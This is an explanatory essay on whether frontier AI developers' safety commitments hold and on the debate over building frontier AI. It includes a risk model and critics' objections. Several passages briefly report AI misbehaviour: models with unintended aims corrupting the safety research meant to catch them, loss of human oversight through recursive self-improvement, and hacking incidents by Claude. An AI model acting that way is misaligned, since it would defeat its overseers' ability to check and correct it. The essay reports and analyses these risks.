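# Safety-Focused AI Developers at the Frontier: The Case for Building and Whether Safety Commitments Hold

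## Safety-focused AI developers and the promises they have made

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. There are only a few, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are among the most prominent. All three have founders who thought early on that advanced AI could do enormous harm as well as enormous good. OpenAI and Anthropic also began with an explicit safety mission, meaning a stated purpose of making advanced AI safe or beneficial, ranked above or beside profit. Since then the companies have made many safety commitments, which are public promises to do or not do something for the sake of safety.

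Their leaders say openly that the technology could end in catastrophe. In May 2023 the heads of all three companies signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of human extinction from AI in the same class as pandemics and nuclear war. In October 2026 Anthropic told investors, in the prospectus for its initial public offering (IPO), that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has estimated the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Yet the three companies build some of the world's strongest models and are trying to build stronger ones.

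Much of the present dispute concerns recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build more capable successors with less and less human work. Models already write code and carry out research for the companies that train them. If a model helps produce a better one, that model can do more of the work on the next. Each round might then go faster than the last, with people checking less of it. Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus that its models perform a growing share of its research, including its safety research, so a model with aims its developers did not intend could corrupt the work meant to catch it. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), nevertheless read the prospectus as a plan centered on recursive self-improvement, since Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to rivals without it. On the day the shares began trading, more than 100 protesters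 outside the company's San Francisco headquarters demanded a ban on the practice, according to Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*.

### Three foundings

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Their stated aim was to "solve intelligence" and then use that to solve other problems. Google bought the company in 2014 and merged it with another of its research groups in 2023 to form Google DeepMind, which is part of a large, conventional, publicly traded company.

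OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit. OpenAI (2015) announced that its goal was to advance digital intelligence for the benefit of humanity as a whole, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The founders thought nobody could predict when human-level AI would come within reach, and by then they wanted there to be a leading research institution that could put a good outcome for everyone above its own interest. They planned to share any patents with the world and encourage researchers to publish. Donors including Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Peter Thiel committed $1 billion, though OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years. Musk has since said he helped start OpenAI partly because he distrusted Google's lead in AI.

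Seven former OpenAI employees, led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded Anthropic in 2021. Several former employees told Nolan that the group left mainly because it thought OpenAI's leaders took safety too lightly and were not trustworthy enough to control such a powerful technology. Some said that personal conflict between Altman and Dario Amodei also played a part. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, for humanity's long-term benefit. OpenAI and Anthropic were thus both founded at least partly out of distrust of an existing developer, and each added a competitor to the field.

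### Why the work needs outside money

Training a frontier model takes very large numbers of specialised chips running for long periods, along with many experiments that never become a product. The developer pays for this before it knows what the finished model will earn. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and future models, compared with $2.4 billion to serve existing customers, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). The $9.7 billion was nearly ten times the total that OpenAI's donors pledged in 2015.

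Anthropic's future spending commitments are far larger. Ortutay reported in *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) that by November 2026 the company had committed itself, through leases and other deals, to pay $900 billion for computing power and infrastructure over the coming years. About $70 billion of that falls due within twelve months. No philanthropist gives on that scale. Anthropic's IPO, the largest in history, raised $81 billion.

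Mowshowitz calculated in October that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion, and that more cash came in than went out during the first half of the year, so the company is not relying on its next investment to keep operating. Its financial strain comes from what it has promised to buy. Anthropic must pay much of this money even if customers use its models very little, and many of those customers can cut their use or leave at short notice. "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly", it told investors. Anthropic would have to keep making these payments while honouring a safety commitment that held back a profitable model for six months.

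### Five things that can make a promise bind

Safety commitments differ considerably in what happens if the developer changes its mind. Some depend only on the developer's word, while others give someone else a vote or a legal claim.

| What the promise rests on | Example | Who can change it | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement of intent | OpenAI's mission statement | OpenAI | No one directly; staff and critics can object |
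| Published policy | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Anthropic | Anthropic; outsiders can compare versions |
| Contract term | Anthropic's limits on military use of its models | The two parties, by agreement | Either party, in court |
| Corporate structure | The right of Anthropic's trustees to elect most of its board | Stockholders, under the company's own rules | The trustees, by voting |
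| Duty in law | The duty of a public benefit corporation's directors to balance profit with other interests | The legislature; the company can also give up the status | Stockholders with a large enough holding |

OpenAI's changes to its mission statement show how easily a company can revise a statement of intent. Gioino, in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (2026), noted that the word "safely" had been removed. The programmer Simon Willison, in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (2026), placed the largest cut in 2024, when OpenAI reduced several sentences to one about ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Even the founding announcement exists in two forms. In the copy that Conn posted the same day in *OpenAI Announced* (2015), OpenAI wanted AI as widely distributed "as is possible safely"; the version now on OpenAI's website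 has only "as possible". These changes don't prove that OpenAI takes less care than it did, since a company can drop a word and keep the practice. But nobody outside the company had to agree to them, and a reader who relied on the old wording has little recourse.

A published policy is more specific, so a breach is easier to see. Anthropic's website lists eight versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary policy on catastrophic risk, from September 2023 to May 2026, four of them with the changes marked (Anthropic, 2026). This openness has some value, but Anthropic still writes the rules it must follow.

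A contract can look like a firmer commitment than it is, because its terms may restrain the customer rather than the developer. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to give the US government blanket permission to use its models for any lawful purpose, which would have covered mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Limits of this kind bind the customer. Anthropic can go to court if the customer ignores them, but it can also waive them, and a member of the public who was counting on them would ordinarily have no claim under the contract. The customer can also refuse to buy. Nolan reports that President Trump directed all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology after the refusal.

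A rule of corporate structure gives particular people the power to decide. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, can elect and remove a majority of the board, according to *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a late version of Anthropic's prospectus. How much this constrains the company depends on who can override the trustees, and Mowshowitz concluded from the October version that the founders and employees can override them if they act together.

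### Directors' duties and the public benefit corporation

Stockholders own a company but do not run it. They elect a board of directors, which appoints and can dismiss the chief executive and approves the largest decisions. The law requires directors to inform themselves properly before they decide and to act in the interests of the company and its stockholders instead of their own.

Most large American companies incorporate in Delaware and so fall under its corporate law. Directors of a conventional Delaware corporation may consider the interests of staff, customers or the public only to the extent that doing so advances the stockholders' financial interests, as the law firm Cooley explained in *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don’t Apply to PBC* (2026). Such a board can still delay a dangerous model on the ground that a disaster would ruin the company. Courts give directors wide latitude to judge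 what will be profitable in the long run, so in practice a conventional board can spend heavily on safety if it can connect the spending to the business. The hard case is when caution would permanently cost the stockholders money and benefit only other people.

A public benefit corporation (PBC), a form Delaware introduced in 2013, is a for-profit company whose founding certificate states a public benefit. Section 365 of the Delaware Code requires its directors to balance the financial interests of stockholders, the best interests of the people the company's conduct materially affects, and the stated benefit. Anthropic and OpenAI are PBCs, while Google DeepMind's parent, Alphabet, is a conventional corporation.

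A Delaware ruling in 2026 made the difference more concrete. Directors who sell control of a conventional company must seek the highest value reasonably available for its stockholders, a rule known as *Revlon* after the 1986 case that established it. The Delaware Court of Chancery held that directors of a PBC do not have to pursue the highest price to the exclusion of the public benefit and the other people affected, according to Law360's *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (2026). By that reasoning, the board of a PBC that builds AI could reject the highest offer because it thought a lower bidder would handle the technology more carefully.

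So the law protects a board that gives up some profit for safety, but does much less to compel a board that would prefer not to. The statute requires directors to balance the three interests but does not rank them. Directors owe outsiders no duty on account of the public benefit, even though the benefit Anthropic names is to humanity. They also meet their obligations to stockholders if a balancing decision is informed, free of personal interest, and not one that every person of sound judgment would reject. This is a low standard, and a board that took safety seriously but decided that commercial strength served it best could easily meet it.

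Only stockholders who together own at least 2% of the company's shares can sue to enforce the balancing duty. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, the threshold is either 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. Listing therefore greatly lowered the threshold for Anthropic. At its IPO valuation of $1.5 trillion, a 2% stake would have been worth about $30 billion, while $2 million worth of shares was about 24,000 shares at the offer price of $83. A group of investors who cared about the mission could plausibly assemble that many, though most shareholders have a financial reason to hope that such a suit fails.

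A company can also vote to give up its PBC status, but it cannot vote to exempt itself from a statute that applies to every developer. According to Cooley, Delaware in 2020 dropped the requirement that a supermajority of stockholders approve a conversion into or out of PBC status. Unless its charter requires more, a PBC can now become a conventional corporation if its board proposes the change and a simple majority of the votes approves it.

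### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI made an early commitment about racing in its 2018 Charter. It was concerned that the last stage of work on artificial general intelligence (AGI) could become a competition with no time for proper precautions. It defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI wrote, "we commit to stop competing with and start assisting this project." It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

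This promise is striking because keeping it would mean giving up the race to a rival when winning would be worth most. In the terms of the table above, it is a statement of intent. OpenAI would judge whether the other project shared its values, whether it was careful enough, and whether its odds of success had passed one half. Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded on a safety mission, is an obvious candidate for such a project, and the two companies compete hard for the same customers.

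For some years OpenAI presented its promise to step aside as a real safeguard. *Planning for AGI and beyond* listed it beside a cap on shareholders' earnings and described both as ways to align the company's incentives with a good outcome. OpenAI removed the cap when it restructured in 2025. In April 2026 its chief executive published a new set of operating principles, and the journalist Anna Desmarais pointed out in *OpenAI just changed its principles* (2026) that the promise was missing from them.

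Altman's *Our principles* (2026) is looser than the Charter. He expects periods in which OpenAI will need to work with governments, international agencies and other AGI efforts to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". He names no act, beneficiary or rough trigger, all of which the Charter specified. He promises openness about when, how and why the company's principles change, but does not explain why he left the Charter's clause out. OpenAI still hosts the Charter on its website, so it is unclear whether the company has withdrawn the promise or only stopped repeating it.

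But from the start, OpenAI also wrote in the Charter that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to have any effect on how AGI changed society, because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient".

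## The case for building frontier AI in order to make it safer

OpenAI's claim that it had to be at the cutting edge to have any effect is one step in a longer argument, which Anthropic has developed more fully than its rivals. The main early statement is Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023). The company's chief executive restated the argument in November 2026: Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wrote that a careful company could make the overall risk from AI lower than it would be if the company did not exist. The argument has five premises:

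1. Powerful AI is coming, whichever company abstains.
2. A careful developer would build it more safely than the others would.
3. Only a company at the frontier can do the most important safety research, influence its rivals and get a proper hearing from lawmakers.
4. Staying at the frontier takes products and a great deal of capital.
5. The good that such a company does outweighs the harm it does by speeding up the field.

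The first four could all be true and the conclusion still false, because the fifth is a question of amounts.

### Powerful AI is coming anyway

In 2023 Anthropic put the chance of broadly human-level AI within ten years at more than 10%, mainly because the computation used to train the largest models had been growing about tenfold a year. In 2019 several of the company's future founders had worked out scaling laws, which predict how much a model improves as it gets larger and trains on more data. Training a model still cost far less than the Hubble Space Telescope, so spending could grow much further. Anthropic said it might prefer a transition that took centuries, but that it had to prepare for the one it expected.

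This forecast that the technology will arrive doesn't imply that it would arrive just as soon without Anthropic. Its founders had also led the training of GPT-3, one of the models that made the trend famous, so they were partly forecasting the results of their own work.

The argument depends on a claim about what would have happened if the company had not acted as it did. Amodei makes such a claim when he writes of "a sizable number of actors that can build powerful AI". He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that it would be undesirable because authoritarian states must not get there first, the benefits are great, and he believes safe AI is possible. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

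Two months earlier, Amodei (2026) had argued more starkly in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that not building AI either deprives humanity of the benefits or leaves the technology to authoritarian powers. A company cannot fully claim both reasons for building. If other developers would build the same systems just as soon, patients will get the new medicines anyway, so the benefits are no reason for this particular company to take part. If the company's absence would delay the medicines, it would also delay the dangers.

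The first possibility leads to what philosophers call a replaceability argument, in which an act is permissible, or less wrong, because someone else would do it if you did not. Amodei's case rests partly on this argument and partly on the benefits.

### What a careful developer could change

Replaceability alone would justify very little, since it would excuse a careless developer as easily as a careful one. The argument also requires that the size of the risk depend on who builds the AI. Amodei rejects the idea that developing AI is like rolling dice with a fixed probability of disaster. Whether someone can use a model to make a biological weapon depends on its developer's safeguards and tests. The risk of people losing control of a model depends on how carefully the developer trains it, how well the developer can see its internal workings, and whether the developer will hold it back when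 something looks wrong.

Anthropic was less confident in 2023 and described three kinds of scenario. In optimistic scenarios, existing techniques are already nearly good enough, so it matters less who builds advanced AI. In intermediate scenarios, catastrophe is a real possibility, but a large scientific effort can prevent it. In pessimistic scenarios, nobody can make advanced AI safe, and it should not be built. Anthropic's job would then be to collect the evidence and "sound the alarm" so that the world's institutions could stop the work.

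The case for building is therefore strongest if the problem is hard but solvable. Mowshowitz (2026) argues similarly in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Anthropic looks great if the difficulties are within the range of its methods, but that things look grim for everyone if they go well beyond it. A company cannot easily tell which situation it is in. Anthropic itself warned that a pessimistic world might look like an optimistic one until someone had built very powerful systems, and said it should assume it could be in a pessimistic world until it had sufficient evidence otherwise. The company has thus taken on the awkward duty to keep looking for proof that nobody can make its own product safe, and to act on any it finds.

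### Why the company has to be at the frontier

A safety researcher could in principle work on small models, or on other people's. Anthropic gave four reasons why that would not be enough:

- The most serious problems may appear only in systems close to human ability.
- Some safety methods work only on large models. One is Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles.
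- Researchers need to see how both the methods and the problems change as models grow.
- If large models do turn out to be very dangerous, convincing evidence of this will have to come from large models.

In Anthropic's view, buying access to a competitor's model would not be enough for safety research, because researchers who want to examine a model's internal workings or change its training need to develop models themselves. Safety research does not itself require a company to sell anything, but training frontier models costs billions of dollars a year, and Anthropic gets that money from customers and investors.

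Anthropic admitted in 2023 that it faced a difficult trade-off, because safety research could speed up the release of dangerous technology. It generally did not publish its capabilities research. It trained the first version of its model Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research, then began releasing Claude to the public once the gap between it and the best public models had narrowed. This delay let Anthropic study a strong model without showing its competitors what was possible.

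The other reason for being at the frontier is influence. Amodei calls this the "race to the top", the idea that a careful and successful developer pushes its rivals to raise their safety standards. He argues that other companies can adopt the safety methods Anthropic publishes. Responsible practices also attract talented staff, in his view, which gives competitors a reason to match those practices, and published analyses of risk help the public oversee the whole industry. He stresses that he does not mean rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

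Building frontier models can also give a company influence over governments. The company can tell legislators what its model did in tests, and legislators have reason to listen to a large employer that asks for regulation of its own business. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, the pseudonymous critic CA23 (2026) calls that strategy deeply flawed but concedes that commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy and that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

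The argument from influence depends more on leading the field than the argument from research does. A company could do most of the research Anthropic described in 2023 with a model slightly behind the best one, but its influence grows with its lead. Anthropic commented after the White House's AI accord in September 2026 that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei's position is milder, since he says the race to the top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that is not leading.

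But he also concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". In September he called for developers to improve their models more slowly. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic announced on November 30 that it would pause the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Pausing general release does not by itself stop a company from training stronger models or using them internally.

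### Amodei's list of costly choices

In October 2026, Amodei defended Anthropic's record in a public reply to Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer at the advocacy group Encode AI. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a draft AI safety bill Anthropic had shared with Congress had leaked, and that Calvin thought the company's response to the resulting criticism avoided the main issue. Calvin's underlying question was what kind of company Anthropic really was.

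Mowshowitz set out Calvin's nine reasons for doubt alongside Amodei's answers. Four concerned the speed of Anthropic's work: the company had a team designing its own chips, had made deals for $500 billion of computing power, used its models to lead 26% of its AI development tasks, and was spending heavily on computing to accelerate AI research. Amodei replied that these were ordinary business and predated his call to slow down.

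Anthropic removed the unilateral commitments to slow or stop from its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). It also wrote a weaker compliance document with no binding provisions on how the company uses models internally. Amodei defended both changes as necessary for flexibility.

The remaining three were the comment about second place, the draft bill itself, and a letter to Congress that attributed hacking incidents by Claude to a misconfiguration. The bill would have overridden significant parts of state law, and Anthropic later walked back the letter. Amodei agreed that the company could have handled all three better.

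Before taking up Calvin's points, Amodei had listed nine decisions from the past year that he said had improved safety at a real commercial cost:

- supporting SB 53, California's AI safety law, when regulation was politically unpopular
- applying strict safeguards against biological misuse, which competitors sometimes use as a selling point against Anthropic
- delaying the general release of its Mythos models
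- publishing an essay on AI policy
- refusing the Pentagon's terms for military use
- supporting controls on exports to China
- declining to sell to companies under Chinese control
- publishing long reports on its models and their risks
- giving 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund

Of the Mythos delay he wrote: "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead."

This is Amodei's own account of his company, and he chose the examples. Mowshowitz accepted that the sacrifices were substantial but thought that in several cases other legitimate considerations had compelled Anthropic to act. The list is reasonable evidence that the company will give up some revenue, and part of a lead, for safety. It's weaker evidence that the world is safer with Anthropic in it, because how much the company gave up does not show how much danger it removed. Anthropic also remained at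 the frontier throughout, so none of the nine examples shows what it would do if safety required it to give up that position.

Calvin and Amodei also disagree about how to interpret some of the facts. Calvin sees $500 billion of computing deals as a sign that Anthropic is racing. Amodei replied that many of the things Calvin criticised followed from the company's long-standing strategy. If a developer has to be at the frontier to do any good, it has to buy the computing power needed to stay there.

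### A sympathetic recruit's doubts

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave a more troubled defence in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025). He had studied AI risk for almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, and explained why he was leaving to help design Claude's character at Anthropic. He thought that Anthropic was good for the world "in expectation", meaning on average over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probability.

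His reasoning largely follows the premises above. He argues that frontier companies are unusually well placed to do certain kinds of useful work, and that Anthropic is unusually likely to do them. It can study dangerous behaviour in the strongest models and share its findings, set an example of good practice, advocate the right kinds of regulation and pauses, and raise the alarm at the right time. He judges that the value of this work outweighs Anthropic's contribution to racing and risky development, and he felt worse about the field when he imagined it without Anthropic.

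Carlsmith cautioned that anyone who tries this thought experiment also has to imagine what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead, and that many of them might be doing valuable safety work in governments, nonprofits or other AI companies. He was also wary of any case for Anthropic that relied on it taking good actions at crippling commercial cost.

He also conceded a double-digit probability that AI destroys humanity's entire future, and a serious chance that Anthropic itself plays an important part in that. He thought no company had an adequate plan for building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). The best plan he knew of was to get lucky or to have AI systems solve the problem. Those systems would have faults of their own, people would struggle to check their work, and nobody could learn by trial and error from a failure that ended civilisation.

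Carlsmith therefore concluded that the medical and economic benefits do not currently justify the risk of developing superintelligence, and that the only viable justification is that someone else may develop it instead. This defence is narrower than Amodei's. If the other developers could be persuaded or compelled to stop, Carlsmith would have no case for building, while Amodei could still cite the benefits.

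Carlsmith supports a global, enforceable agreement that no one builds superintelligence until people understand far better how to do it safely, and he thinks a wiser world would not allow any company to try. But he does not think Anthropic should therefore shut down alone. He considers the objection that the AI race is like a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party gains by defecting but all would do better if all cooperated, and that Anthropic should therefore act as it wants every developer to act. He replies that some other developers seem determined to keep going whatever anyone else does, so Anthropic's restraint would not lead them to hold back.

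Nate Soares, a prominent critic of the AI companies whose usual pen name is So8res, was unsure what the right thing to do was in such circumstances. But he wrote in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026) that someone who takes on the responsibility of building superintelligence also takes on the greater responsibility of doing everything possible to change those circumstances.

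When a careful developer should quit remains an open question. Carlsmith thought a time might come when Anthropic should drop out of the race, and he wished he were more confident that it would. In a LessWrong comment on *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, a reader quoted Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic but was speaking for himself. Karnofsky said he would stop if he had an AI capable of unlimited harm and saw concrete signs that it aimed to cause it. If he was unsure of its aims, his decision would depend mostly on whether governments and other companies would respond to a pause or laugh and carry on.

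This is a sensible way to think about consequences, but it allows the replaceability argument to apply again when a warning is most needed. If a company finds troubling but inconclusive signs in its newest model and expects competitors to ignore a warning, it may well carry on by Karnofsky's reasoning, even though it entered the race partly to give that warning.

In the same discussion, Carlsmith also acknowledged that a decision to drop out could cost employees who hold shares a lot of money, especially the leaders, who have the most shares and the most influence. He had decided to accept shares himself for the time being, partly so he could donate and partly for his own and his family's security.

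### A risk comparison

A simple calculation shows how large the benefits of entry have to be. The comparison below is only an illustration. It does not come from any developer, and nobody knows the true values. It uses five quantities:

- *r* is the chance of catastrophe if another developer builds very powerful AI first.
- *c* is the chance of catastrophe if the careful company does.
- *q* is the careful company's chance of being first.
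- *s* is the amount by which the careful company lowers its rivals' risk, through its research, example and influence on the law.
- *d* is the risk that its entry adds for everyone, for example by attracting investment and leaving less time for safety research.

If the careful company stays out, the total risk is *r*. If it enters, the total is *qc* + (1 − *q*)(*r* − *s*) + *d*. Entry therefore lowers the total only if

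*q*(*r* − *c*) + (1 − *q*)*s* > *d*.

The first term on the left is the gain from the careful company doing the job itself. The second is the gain from making the others more careful.

Suppose *r* is 30% and *c* is 15%, hypothetical figures from a participant in a forum debate about Anthropic. Suppose also that *q* is 25%. If the company has no effect on its rivals, entry helps only if *d* is below 3.75 percentage points. If it lowers their risk by 2 points, the limit rises to 5.25 points. The table shows how this limit moves when one assumption changes.

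| Assumption | Limit on *d* if *s* = 0 | Limit on *d* if *s* = 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| *r* = 30%, *c* = 15%, *q* = 25% | 3.75 points | 5.25 points |
| Pressure raises *c* to 25% | 1.25 points | 2.75 points |
| *q* is only 10% | 1.5 points | 3.3 points |
| *r* is only 20%, because perhaps nobody else would build it | 1.25 points | 2.75 points |

Most of the danger remains even on the favourable figures. With *s* at 2 points and no added risk, the total risk falls from 30% to 24.75%. A company could be right to enter and still be taking part in something no one should be doing, which is roughly Carlsmith's position.

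Influence over rivals also matters, because one of them will probably be first. At these odds, lowering the rivals' risk by one point does as much good as lowering the company's own risk by three. That gives Amodei a good reason to centre his case on the race to the top, but it also makes the case much weaker if rivals do not follow.

But these quantities depend on one another. Money spent to raise *q* can easily raise *d* as well, a tension Amodei concedes. And *c* has to cover more than the first system, since a careful company that builds it does not prevent a careless one from building another a month later. The careful company could use its lead to make its own systems safer or to persuade others to wait, but CA23 predicts that Anthropic's lead will be less than a month.

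The comparison counts only the risk of catastrophe. It leaves out AI's benefits, and it will not persuade anyone who thinks a company has no right to impose such a risk. For those who accept the comparison, the dispute over whether others would have built the technology anyway, and as soon, is about *r* and *d*, and the dispute over the race to the top is about *s*. Whether *c* stays low depends on whether the company's safety commitments survive pressure from competitors, investors, lawsuits and governments. If those pressures made the careful company as dangerous as its rivals, its entry would help only through its influence on them, and with *s* at 2 points the limit on *d* would be 1.5.

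## The case against building, and the case for building only on conditions

A developer that relies on the risk comparison has to estimate the risks itself, and then acts on those estimates on everyone else's behalf. Some critics think no safety-minded group should do this. Others might excuse it, but only if the company is doing all it can to end the race it has joined.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 drew wide public attention to the dispute. He had spent three years researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he accused AI companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He thought neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly. He said OpenAI's staff had not really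 taken in what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood the danger well but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible.

Two senior colleagues who stayed at Anthropic publicly supported parts of this. Evan Hubinger, who leads its research on alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend), put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He added that the company does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". So Coxon and these colleagues largely agree about the danger but disagree about whether someone who sees it should help build the technology.

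### Four objections to building at all

Building frontier AI endangers people who never agreed to the risk. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team to join METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) warned that the companies' present course would expose society to "an unprecedented level of risk". Most of the people at risk own no shares in these companies and have no say in what the companies train.

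This objection applies even when the risk comparison favours the careful company. On the favourable figures in the previous section, the total risk falls from 30% to 24.75%, but 3.75 percentage points of that are the chance that the careful company itself causes the catastrophe. William Saunders, who worked on OpenAI's alignment teams for three years, thought a one-in-a-thousand risk of destroying the world would probably have been too high for the first nuclear test. A 3.75% risk is more than 37 times that.

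A defender can reply that other developers have already put everyone in danger, and that people would presumably prefer a lower total risk. This is a good reply if the risk estimates are right, but the company makes those estimates itself, and nobody has asked the people at risk what they prefer.

Another objection is that every developer can make the same argument. In October 2026, Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped create modern AI, called on safety-minded staff to quit. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) wrote that each American company believes it must get there before the others and claims that only it will use the technology morally. He rejects this argument from all of them, and he also rejects the argument that the United States must get there before China.

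Suppose that five developers are equally careful, but each believes its own systems carry a 15% risk and everyone else's carry 30%. Each has a one-in-five chance of being first, and each one's entry adds one point to the total risk. Every developer then calculates that its entry removes three points of risk and adds one, lowering the total by two. Because they are in fact equally careful, nothing is removed, and together they raise the total by five points. Their reasoning is valid, but each is wrong to believe it is safer than the others. A company that really is more careful could still be right to enter, but its sincerity doesn't help outsiders tell it apart from the others.

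The people who make these judgments also stand to gain from going ahead. Bengio says he played down colleagues' warnings for years, "believing what I needed to believe" so that he could keep doing work he loved. Attachment to the work can bias judgment even without a financial motive.

Zarkesh (2026) argues in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* that good intentions can have the same effect. Shaya Zarkesh led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic and quit around the end of August. If employees think their company will do more good than its competitors, he argues, keeping it ahead looks altruistic, which makes compromising on safety easier to justify. He was disturbed by how high the bar seemed to be for any decision that risked Anthropic falling behind. By his account, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to work on capabilities at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating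 it, and eventually came to see pushing the frontier forward as desirable.

Hubinger's and Marks's statements count against the simplest version of this objection, since their jobs have not led them to deny the danger. Marks said that more senior employees worry more. But someone can be honest about the size of the danger and still flatter their own company compared with its rivals. The case for building depends on that comparison, which is much harder for outsiders to check.

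The last objection is that a reputation for safety makes the race look respectable and draws talented people into it. Amodei's account of recruitment supports the point about talent. He writes in his November essay that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice, and he offers this as evidence for the race to the top.

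But the same recruits also help build stronger models. Zarkesh joined in October 2024 largely because he believed people who understood the risks should be the ones developing AGI. His first job was research on training models to use computers, which makes them more capable. In the risk comparison, work like his adds to *d*, the danger the careful company creates for everyone, while any improvement in other companies' practices adds to *s*. Nobody has measured either effect well enough to say which is larger.

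### Bengio's advice to leave

Bengio concedes that people have real reasons to stay at a frontier company, above all access to information and resources that the public lacks. But he thinks the companies' safety efforts are not slowing the race enough, partly because those efforts sometimes conflict with releasing the next model. He also doubts that governments will regulate in time.

He objects to building AI under pressure from shareholders and rivals, not to building it at all. He founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to develop AI that is safe by design, and the governments of Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it. He also has a personal interest in the argument, since he tells his readers that LawZero and groups like it lack "people like you".

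If the most careful employees follow his advice and leave, but the company carries on at the same speed, it will build the same systems with fewer people inside to object. Leaving does more good if it slows the company down, or if those who go can achieve more outside. Carlsmith noted that Anthropic's staff might otherwise be doing valuable safety work elsewhere, and Benton's move to METR is an example.

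Staying is also worth less if the people who stay have stopped trying to change the company's course. In an interview that Bengio quotes, Coxon described an "atmosphere of almost resignation" among colleagues, who had accepted that the race was happening and concentrated on making their own part of the work as safe as they could. Their work may still prevent some accidents, but it gives the company no reason to slow down.

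### The MisAnthropic Statement

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It makes four charges:

- Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could slip out of people's control and put too much power in a few hands, "yet races to build it first".
- It "uses safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public".
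- It "has quietly weakened its safety pledges".
- It has "lobbied for self-serving regulation".

The signers conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company" and urge people to reject its "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good".

The signatories are an unusual mixture, including the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker, several winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics, and the heads of groups that campaign for a pause in AI development. Thomas Wolf, who co-founded the AI company Hugging Face, also signed, as did Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible under the name Beff Jezos.

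Verdon can hardly object to speed in itself, but he and the other signers share alarm at what Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, calls "a company that convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*). The statement is therefore good evidence of how widely people distrust Anthropic's claim to be the responsible builder. It is much weaker evidence that the signers agree nobody should build, and a few of them run AI companies themselves.

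The charge of racing has the most support. The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) cites a leaked 2023 presentation in which Anthropic offered investors a "next-gen algorithm for AI self-teaching". It also cites a METR report with evidence that Anthropic's use of AI had made AI development nearly twice as fast, and quotes the company's warning to investors that it might "imminently" meet its own policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress. The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, calls Anthropic the guiltiest of all the AI companies. This evidence supports the claim that Anthropic is building what it warns about, but it doesn't compare Anthropic with OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The statement singles Anthropic out because the company "uniquely portrays itself as an AI safety company".

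Readers can object to Anthropic dropping its unilateral commitments to pause, but the word "quietly" is harder to defend. Anthropic published the policy that made the change and keeps the earlier versions on its website.

Writing about racing in November, Amodei said that Anthropic had made many mistakes but that its record "validates the overall strategy". He also said that the industry now needs to slow down. He had already defended the changes to the company's safety policy as necessary flexibility.

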